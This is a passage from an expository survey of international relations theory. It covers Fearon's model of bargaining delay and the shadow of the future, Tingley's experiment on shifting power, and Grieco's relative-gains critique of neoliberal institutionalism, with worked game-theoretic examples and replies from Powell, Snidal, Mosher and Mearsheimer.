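| Yearly discount | w over one year | Value of the prize | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year | Longest tolerable detection time |
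|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 10 | 1 year | 63% | 2.2 years |
| 5% | 0.95 | 20 | 2 years | 39% | 4.5 years |
| 2% | 0.98 | 50 | 5 years | 18% | 11.2 years |

Patient states can thus tolerate slower detection of cheating, but they may also take longer to agree. Long delay is not inevitable, because the game also has equilibria in which one side may concede at the start.

In the model so far, each state knows how much the other loses from delay, which Fearon considered implausible. He therefore also analyzed a version in which each state knows only its own loss, which is somewhere between 1 and 2 a year. States that lose less hold out longer, and holding out shows the other side that their losses are low. With a discount of 10 percent, a state that loses 2 a year concedes at once, one that loses 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one that loses 1.1 holds out for about seventeen.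 Halving the discount doubles the last two periods.

The most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are possible. If states can propose any compromise, there is no single theoretical prediction. With full information they usually agree immediately, but when they are unsure of each other, some equilibria involve long delays and others do not. Delay may also be better than war. *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* analyzes crises in which a dissatisfied state can stop negotiating and go to war. If that state is not too impatient, there are equilibria in which the two sides settle peacefully after a delay.

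### Evidence that governments hold out

In the GATT's Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies. Fearon found little sign in either round that fear of cheating was the main obstacle. But he also recognized that this kind of evidence is biased, because governments that expect cheating to ruin any deal have no reason to negotiate seriously. Anyone who studies serious negotiations will therefore see plenty of hard bargaining and miss many of the enforcement problems. Trade rounds are also complicated and divisive at home, which can slow them down whatever governments think about the future.

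To reduce this bias, Fearon examined American and Soviet arms control across the 1950s and 1960s, including the years without serious talks. Monitoring explains part of the record. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and the two governments first agreed on things they could check from outside, such as nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which they banned in 1963. Satellites later allowed them to verify the missile limits of 1972. But Fearon doubted that better monitoring would have produced a treaty in the 1950s. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting enough in return. Fearon interpreted this as holding out, accepting the expense of an arms race to get a better settlement later. The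 political scientist Matthew Evangelista had instead described the arms negotiations as Deadlock, because most American officials seemed to prefer an arms race to any agreement they could realistically get.

The memo is good evidence that Dulles expected the Soviet Union to give way first, but weaker evidence about the shadow of the future. Dulles was arguing from what the race would cost the Soviet Union, and Fearon had no matching case in which less patient leaders settled sooner. Fearon called his assessment preliminary and acknowledged that leaders' discount rates are very difficult to measure. His broader comparisons are also poorly matched. Territorial disputes and civil wars, where any settlement should last a long time, often drag on, while governments quickly agree on joint intervention in currency markets. But these cases differ in much more than how long an agreement would last.

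Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested the prediction with a more observable measure, the intended duration of a treaty. In a random sample of agreements on different issues, those without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements. This comparison of many negotiations supports the prediction more strongly than Fearon's own cases do. However, governments choose how long a treaty will run, and Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that they use fixed terms as insurance against unpredictable events. Fixed-term and open-ended agreements therefore arise in different circumstances, which may explain some of the difference in negotiating time.

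If Fearon is right, the longer governments expect a regime to last, the harder they will fight over its rules. This would be another reason regimes are easier to maintain than to create. But he also thought that existing regimes could shorten bargaining. Governments can look to earlier agreements for where to settle the next one, and a government that blocks a deal risks blame for endangering the whole regime. When many states take part, the rest may also go ahead without a government that holds out. France and Germany raised this possibility with Britain in the 1980s, during talks on the Single European Act, which committed the European Community to a single internal market.

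### When power is about to shift

Concern for the future can also cause conflict when one side is about to become stronger. Tingley tested this in the laboratory in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), partly because the shadow of the future is hard to measure elsewhere. A 2009 study by Bearce, Floros and McKibben had inferred it from shared membership in international organizations, economic growth and the timing of elections, but Tingley doubted that these measures isolated the shadow of the future from other influences.

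The experiment used a model that Fearon published in 1995. Player A proposes how to divide a dollar, and player B accepts or rejects the offer. If B rejects it, each player loses 20 cents, and a lottery decides who takes the whole dollar in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery is 30 percent in the first round and 70 percent from the second round on. Thirty-six students played with a continuation probability of 0.3 and another thirty-six with 0.7.

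When the probability of another round is 0.7, a pair can expect to play 3⅓ rounds. If B rejects the first offer, it has a 70 percent chance of a dollar in each round, which is worth about $2.13 after subtracting the 20 cents. If B accepts, A can give it at most the whole dollar in the first round, and B can expect only 24 cents a round after that, for a total of $1.56. B should therefore reject every first offer. A would promise to be more generous later, but it cannot commit to keeping that promise once it is stronger. When the probability of another round is 0.3, a second round is unlikely, and B should accept any first offer of at least 73 cents.

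The students played the whole sequence of matches twice. The first time, B players rejected about the same share of first offers in both groups, 54 percent at 0.7 and 55 percent at 0.3. The second time, they rejected 63 percent at 0.7 and 51 percent at 0.3, a difference in the predicted direction that falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.08). The result was clearer for offers of 70 cents or more, where the model predicts the largest gap. B players rejected 61 percent of these offers at 0.7 and 35 percent at 0.3. But the students were far from following the model exactly, since B players at 0.7 still accepted more than a third of the offers it predicts they would refuse.

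Tingley's experiment does not test Fearon's argument about delay, because B's refusal ends the bargaining and leaves no delay to measure. B also refuses because later terms will be worse, whereas a state in Fearon's 1998 model refuses today's terms in the hope of better ones, and whichever deal the states reach can last.

The risk from shifting power complicates the usual view that a short shadow of the future helped cause the war in 1914. Tingley noted that Van Evera also described long-term worries about who would control the continent. The more a leader who expected to lose that contest cared about the future, the more reason he would have had to fight in 1914.

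## Relative gains: Grieco's realist critique and the replies

An agreement can shift power between states even if both sides keep it. If two states open their markets and one grows faster as a result, the other may later face a stronger rival. Joseph Grieco based his realist critique of neoliberal institutionalism on this possibility in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Axelrod, Keohane and Lipson had treated cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation, and proposed repeated dealings, reciprocity and better information as remedies. Those remedies do not help a government that expects its partner to comply but fears that the agreement will shift power toward that partner.

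Grieco thought the neoliberals had overlooked this fear because they assumed in their models that a state cares only about its own payoff, its absolute gain. Arthur Stein, another theorist of regimes, had acknowledged that this was "very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest." For realists, anarchy leaves states without a protector as well as without anyone to enforce promises. A state's security therefore depends on its capabilities relative to those of others, and Grieco called states "defensive positionalists," meaning that they try above all to stop others from gaining ground on them. In a passage quoted in Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), Grieco concluded that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes its partners are gaining more, even if its own gain is large.

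Grieco also put the argument into a utility function, a formula for how much a state values an outcome:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two payoffs. If k were 0, the state would care only about its absolute gain. Grieco held that k is always above 0, even between allies.

### What the fear does to the repeated game

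With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and k = 0.5, mutual cooperation is still worth 3 and mutual defection 1, because the two states' payoffs are equal in each case. The value of exploiting the partner rises to 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, and the value of being exploited falls to 0 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.5. The minimum w at which Tit for Tat deters alternating defection, (T − R)/(R − S), therefore rises from 2/3 to 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. As k grows, this threshold approaches 1 without reaching it, so sufficiently patient states can still cooperate if they gain equally.

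Unequal gains are a bigger problem. Suppose mutual cooperation gives one state 3 and its partner 4, and the other payoffs stay the same. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 − k to the first state. Once k exceeds 2, that is less than the 1 it gets from mutual defection, so the game becomes Deadlock and no value of w can sustain cooperation. Tit for Tat fails once k reaches 0.5, because the first state then does better by alternating between defection and cooperation, which keeps the two sides' totals roughly equal. A harsher strategy, which answers any defection with permanent defection, can keep the first state cooperating as long as k is below 2.

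The table gives the lowest w at which the first state keeps cooperating.

| k | Gains of 3 and 3, Tit for Tat | Gains of 3 and 4, Tit for Tat | Gains of 3 and 4, permanent retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | none | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.88 | none | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.92 | none | none |

The first column depends on the function rewarding a state for being ahead as much as it penalizes a state for being behind, which fits poorly with the idea of defensive states. If a lead brought no extra satisfaction, then with k at 0.5, exploiting the partner would be worth 5 and being exploited −2.5. The required w would fall to 1/2, because a state that alternates would suffer more whenever its partner retaliated. A purely defensive state would be more reluctant to cooperate first, but it would be easier to keep it cooperating. The Deadlock result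 would stay the same, because the state is behind in that case.

Much therefore depends on the size of k. Grieco developed the argument in his 1990 book, *Cooperation among Nations*. According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, an unsigned set of study notes on the book, k is lower among long-term allies who face a common enemy, and higher when a state is in relative decline or its partner can easily convert gains into military capabilities.

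Lieshout noticed that Grieco's function and his verbal rule give different answers. Under the rule, a state refuses any deal from which its partner gains more. Under the function with k = 0.7, a state that gets 25 while its partner gets 60 has a utility of 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts if the alternative is worth nothing. The verbal rule is less plausible than the function, though Lieshout counted the difference against the function, because, as Lieshout also pointed out, a state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Any sensible version of the argument has to compare a deal with what happens without it, as the test for Deadlock does.

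Neoliberals think lasting commitments help because they lengthen the shadow of the future, but on Grieco's argument, a state that fears a growing gap in gains has a reason to want a way out. According to notes on Knowt, Grieco recommended balancing firm commitments with escape clauses, so that a state can leave or renegotiate if the distribution of gains becomes dangerously unequal. This supports flexible commitments more than short ones, since a long treaty with an exit clause would serve the same purpose. Side payments are another remedy, and the notes cite the subsidies that helped bring Ireland and Italy into the European Monetary System.

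### The Tokyo Round codes

Grieco tested the two theories on the codes of conduct that governments negotiated in the Tokyo Round to limit non-tariff barriers, such as product standards and subsidies. He studied how the codes worked from 1980 to 1987, with particular attention to the United States and the European Community. The table follows Knowt's account and separates the two halves of the code on subsidies and countervailing duties (tariffs that offset a foreign subsidy).

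| Code | Effectiveness | Relations between the US and the EC |
|---|---|---|
| Customs valuation | High | Cooperative |
| Import licensing | High | Not classified |
| Countervailing duties | High | Cooperative |
| Anti-dumping | Intermediate | Cooperative |
| Technical barriers | Intermediate | Discordant |
| Government procurement | Intermediate | Discordant |
| Subsidies | Low | Discordant |

Grieco found that the Community cooperated where it was satisfied with its relative gains and resisted where it expected the United States to gain more. It believed the technical barriers code favored the American system of setting standards, which relied partly on private bodies, over Europe's more centralized ones. It opposed extending the procurement code to state-owned enterprises because the United States had fewer of them, so American exporters would have won new customers without the United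 States offering comparable access in return. Yet the Community was already doing well from both codes in absolute terms, and a state that cares only about its own payoff should have wanted more cooperation under them.

The conditions that neoliberals emphasize predicted the results poorly. The committees on subsidies and procurement were the most active, but their codes were among the less effective. The procurement code had the fewest members and only mixed success. The evidence on activity is weak, however, because a committee with serious disputes has more reason to meet. The number of meetings also does not measure the shadow of the future, which can hardly have varied much between codes because the same governments expected to go on trading with each other under all of them.

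Some of the evidence for Grieco's own explanation is also ambiguous. The Community expected stricter rules on farm subsidies to cost it foreign exchange and hurt its producers, an absolute loss that any self-interested government would resist. In procurement, a government might refuse a lopsided extension because it hopes for a better one, as in Fearon's account of bargaining. European state enterprises and their suppliers also had their own reasons to dislike foreign competition. In *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, a review that covers Grieco's book, Milner (1992) criticized the literature for a "remarkable neglect of domestic politics."

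The choice of partners is also a problem, because most Community members were military allies of the United States and all faced the Soviet Union, so k should have been low. Grieco's supporters can reply that a fear strong enough to appear among allies must be even stronger among rivals. But something other than fear for security may have driven European policy. Separating these explanations would require cases in which a state's own gain stays the same while its partner's gain, or the threat from that partner, varies.

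### Whether the payoffs already include relative gains

Joanne Gowa had raised the problem two years before Grieco in *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), a review of Axelrod's book. Axelrod had partly answered it in the book, where he wrote that the payoffs already include any concern a player has for the other's interests. On this view, a government that resents its partner's gains has a lower R or a higher T, and the analyst uses those payoffs in the usual condition on w.

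This answer is logically sound, and the calculations above follow it, but it makes the theory less useful in practice. An economist can estimate what a tariff cut is worth to each country. To tell whether the two governments are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or in Deadlock, the analyst must also know k, which nobody can observe directly. This strengthens Jervis's complaint that the approach takes preferences as given.

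In the extreme case, a state cares only about the gap between its own gains and its partner's. Tit for Tat is useless to such a state because it never defects more often than the other player and so can never outscore that player. Axelrod accepted in a note that maximizing relative gains makes the game zero-sum, and that permanent defection is then the only dominant strategy for any value of w. With his payoffs, a lead of 5 for one side is a deficit of 5 for the other, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0. Gowa added that a state may dislike its partner's gains and still care about other things, so the game need not become zero-sum.

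*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) makes a more radical objection, inspired by Harrison Wagner's work on bargaining. It argues that whatever states might fight over is divisible, and that a larger share for one is a smaller share for the other, so all gains are relative. Its example is the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the war of 1962. India got less than it wanted, and any goodwill that followed did not change the division. The essay is right that the two sides cannot both gain territory, but both can gain by settling if failing to agree means continued military expense or a risk of war.

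### Whether force is a live option

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Robert Powell moved the argument from what states want to the situation they are in. Economists explain a monopolist's higher prices by the market it operates in, not by supposing that it cares more about profit than a competitive firm does. Powell treated states the same way. In his account, they try to do as well as they can for themselves, and a partner's gains matter to them only if the partner might use those gains against them. That depends on whether the losses from war would be small enough to make it worth considering.

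A simple example, which is not Powell's own model, shows how this can work without any k. Two states get 1 each this year without a trade deal, but with one the first gets 3 and the second gets 4. Next year each holds half of a territory worth 30, and either can fight for all of it. A state's chance of winning equals its share of this year's gains. Without the deal, the chances are even and neither profits from fighting. With the deal, the second state wins with probability 4/7, so it gets 17.1 on average from fighting, minus the cost of war, compared with 15 from peace.

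If war reduces each side's payoff by 1, the second state attacks. The first state then gets 3 + 12.9 − 1 = 14.9 over the two years, less than the 16 it would get without the deal, so it refuses to trade. If war reduces each side's payoff by 3, the second state does not attack, and the first state accepts the deal because it gets 18. The first state's preferences are the same in both cases. These totals weight the two years equally. If w, the weight on next year, were below about 0.64, the first state would accept the deal even if war reduced payoffs by only 1, so a longer shadow of the future makes cooperation harder here.

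Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, observed that Grieco's function could serve as a "reduced form," a shorthand for the effects of a fuller model like this one. Grieco seemed to make the stronger claim that every state's utility must contain a separate term for relative gains. Powell's version is more useful because it treats k as something to explain. It also gives a reason to expect a small k between states with no prospect of fighting each other, which makes it harder to attribute the transatlantic disputes over standards and procurement to fear for security.

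In a purely zero-sum world, anarchy could not make states collectively worse off, because they would have no joint gains to lose. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modeled two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attack and also help a state get its way on disputed issues. The states can cooperate by limiting their arms, but not so far that either comes to prefer war. A state that spends heavily on deterrence gets less out of peace, which makes attacking relatively more attractive to it. Its rival must then arm more to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the rival too. Both states end up worse off, even if neither cares about the other's gains for their own sake.

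### More than two states

Grieco's argument is strongest when a state has a single rival. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but showed that their effect weakens as the number of competitors grows. He also found that relative gains matter much less if the states would not otherwise be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

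The unequal deal shows why the number of states can matter. If a third state stays outside the deal and gets 1, the first state, with 3, trails its partner by 1 but leads the outsider by 2. It has moved ahead of the other two states' average of 2.5, and it would lose that lead by refusing the deal. Relative gains can thus become a reason to cooperate. But the result depends on whom the state fears, and if more than two-thirds of its concern is about its partner, the deal still leaves it worse off in relative terms. Snidal allowed for something like this, concluding that relative gains may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate.

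Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, objected to two assumptions behind this result, arguing that states compare percentage gains rather than absolute amounts and that new states usually come from the breakup of old ones. Suppose a state with resources of 100 gains 3 from a deal and a partner of the same size gains 2, which puts the first state ahead. If the partner splits in two and one successor, with resources of 50, gains the same 2, that successor grows by 4 percent and the first state by 3 percent. With these assumptions, Mosher showed that relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states rises. The analysis yields predictions about breakups, such as that of the Soviet Union, and about mergers, such as European integration.

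Grieco answered Snidal and Powell in a 1993 exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. He charged that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disputed. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. This is a fair point, since a partner can turn its gains into bargaining power as well as military power, and a government may worry about the next trade round without expecting a war. But losing ground in a trade round is much less dangerous than conquest, so this broader fear supports a smaller k.

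### Mearsheimer against the institutionalists

Mearsheimer made the most sweeping attack on institutions in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), written as Western governments were planning to extend institutions such as NATO into eastern Europe. He accepted that states often cooperate, but argued that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have "minimal influence on state behavior." In a 1995 reply, Keohane and Lisa Martin restated Keohane's case for institutions. They added that institutionalist theory "claims to subsume realism," in that specifying when institutions can make a difference also shows when realist propositions hold. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* accepts their account of what institutions do but asks how it differs from what a realist could say. To show that their theory subsumes realism, Keohane and Martin would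 have to identify in advance the conditions under which institutions will fail. Powell's cost of fighting is one such condition, but it comes from a model of war, not a theory of what institutions do.
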